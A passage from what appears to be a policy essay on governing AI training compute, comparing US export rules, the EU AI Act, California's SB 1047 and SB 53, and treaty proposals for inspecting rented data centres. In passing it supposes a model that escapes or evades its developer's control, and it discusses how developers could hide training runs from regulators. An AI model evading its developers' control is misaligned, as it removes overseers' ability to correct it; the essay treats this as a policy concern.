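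The duties apply if the developer puts the model on the EU market, wherever it trained the model. Alibaba would have the same duties for a model trained in Johor, Virginia or Hangzhou. A developer outside the EU generally has to appoint a representative inside it for the Commission to contact. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine these developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

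The EU AI Act's preamble assumes that developers know in advance how much compute they will use, because they have to reserve it. The cloud company that takes the reservation also knows, but the Act doesn't require it to tell the European Commission, which depends mainly on the developer's own count. A developer that trained a model on rented chips in three countries could leave one country's chips out of its count. The Commission could become suspicious if the model performed unusually well, but by then the model would be finished.

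California came close to using cloud companies as a check. Senate Bill 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024, would have applied to anyone operating a cluster capable of at least 10^20 operations per second. That is about 100,000 H100s at their 16-bit speed, or more than 130 times the BIS threshold, and enough to finish a run of 10^26 operations in about a month. When a customer used enough computing power to train a model covered by the bill, the operator would have had to:

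- collect the customer's identity, payment details and business purpose
- assess whether the customer intended to train such a model
- keep records, including internet addresses, for seven years and give them to the state's Attorney General on request
- be able to shut down promptly everything the customer was training or running.

The duty didn't depend on nationality, so an operator would have had to ask OpenAI and Alibaba the same questions. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected mainly that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He was criticizing the threshold more than the customer checks.

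Its successor, Senate Bill 53, dropped the duties on cluster operators. Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally. All covered developers have to report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models fall below the compute threshold, but the law covers a company that has trained even one model above it.

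The law therefore relies on developers to report themselves, with whistleblower protections as a partial check. It does not require a cloud company in California to tell anyone if the company suspects a customer of conducting an undeclared training run.

The federal bills described earlier that would affect compute providers come from the debate about China. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* explains that the House bill covers only "foreign persons", so it would not apply to an American developer. The Senate's version comes closest to a safety law, because it mentions models that escape human control. But it applies only to customers from particular countries, although an American company's model could also escape.

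### What a treaty would ask of renters and hosts

No treaty in force limits training compute. The published proposals would have to solve the three-country problem, because a developer that faces a cap at home could rent chips in a country without one.

In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues (2023) suggest putting pressure on host countries. An international body would certify countries that properly regulate AI within their borders. Certified countries would refuse to import products that depend on AI from uncertified countries, and would stop exporting chips to them. A country like Malaysia would have to regulate its data centres or lose chip imports and part of its export market. Under the November rule, countries that tolerate evasion face a similar threat, but the United States decides alone.

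The strictest proposal mentioned earlier, by Scher and colleagues, would require owners to keep any cluster faster than 16 H100s in a facility that inspectors monitor. Developers would have to declare training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations, and larger runs would be illegal. A customer could avoid these rules by renting chips abroad only if the host country stayed outside the agreement. A participating host country would have to admit inspectors, the provider would have to say who used the chips, and the customer would have to explain what it ran.

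Inspectors could then compare the three accounts. Suppose a monitored data centre in Malaysia runs 10,000 H100s at 40% of peak speed for 90 days, performing about 3.1 × 10^25 operations. If customers' declarations add up to much less, someone has left something out. But a run at the cap of 10^24 operations is only about 3.3% of the total. As discussed earlier, Dean and Larsen estimated that auditing could limit the error in a company's compute records to about 6%. An error of that size could hide a run almost twice as large as the cap, so totals alone would not be enough to enforce it. If the cap were 10^25, a run of that size would be about a third of the data centre's output and much harder to hide there.

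A treaty that limits each country's total compute also needs a rule for which country a rented chip counts toward. If it counts toward the customer's country, the host country could fill up with chips and report none, but if it counts toward the host, a customer's country could stay under its limit by training everything abroad. If both countries had to report each rental, inspectors could match the two records and count the chip once, toward whichever country the treaty specified.

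Disclosure laws would also need to change. A Chinese developer would need Beijing's permission to show its training records to inspectors, and a European provider would need a legal basis for handing over its customer's data. Unlike a unilateral US rule, a treaty can provide both.

Governments have begun with much smaller steps. Ng reports that Singapore, Norway and Finland recently called for practical progress on issues such as reporting AI safety incidents. Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, wants a "coalition of the willing" to take this as far as it can. Incident reporting doesn't involve counting chips or limiting training.

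### Denying a rival or overseeing a developer

The Bureau of Industry and Security says that the November rule will "undermine the ability" of companies in countries of concern to train advanced models on American chips, so the rule succeeds if those companies train less. A safety regulator, by contrast, wants to know whether a model is dangerous and what its developer is doing about it. Four hypothetical cases show how differently the two kinds of law apply.

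| Case | November 2026 rule | EU AI Act's systemic-risk duties | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Californian developer trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations in Texas and sells it in Europe | No licence | Apply | Applies |
| The same developer keeps the model for its own research | No licence | Probably don't apply | Applies |
| A Chinese company uses 5,000 H100s in Japan for a 2 × 10^25 run and releases the model only in China | Licence | Don't apply | Doesn't apply |
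| A Chinese carmaker uses 1,000 H100s in Japan for driver-assistance software | Licence | Don't apply | Doesn't apply |

The developer in the first two rows passes every nationality test because it has no foreign parent, appears on no list and rents its chips at home. Yet its model is the largest of the four. If that model helped a user make a biological weapon, or evaded its developer's control, export law would have offered no chance to intervene. The carmaker has to wait for a licence, although its software poses little risk of either.

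AI safety regulators could use some of the same tools as export control regulators. They could use a provider's customer records to find large undeclared training runs, and power readings to check whether a developer that promised to pause had done so. Both kinds of regulator would benefit if providers could stop a customer's job quickly. SB 1047 combined most of these tools without a nationality test, which shows that customer checks designed for export control don't have to be limited to foreigners.

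Export control can also act earlier, because a licence officer can refuse a licence before training starts, whereas the EU's duties take full effect when a model goes on the market. That may be too late for a model that is dangerous even inside the laboratory. A safety law could involve the provider as early as export control does by requiring a declaration before a large run, and the regulator could then test the model as it develops.

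Export control and safety oversight conflict most over information. Safety oversight works better when developers, including those in rival countries, admit problems. But a Chinese company that reported a dangerous capability to BIS would give the agency a reason to end the company's access to chips. The company would be safer saying nothing, or training on Huawei chips in China, where neither the provider nor the regulator is likely to share anything with Washington. A government that wants both kinds of control could have a separate body receive safety reports and bar export officials from using them in licensing decisions, though companies would still have to believe that officials would follow the rule.
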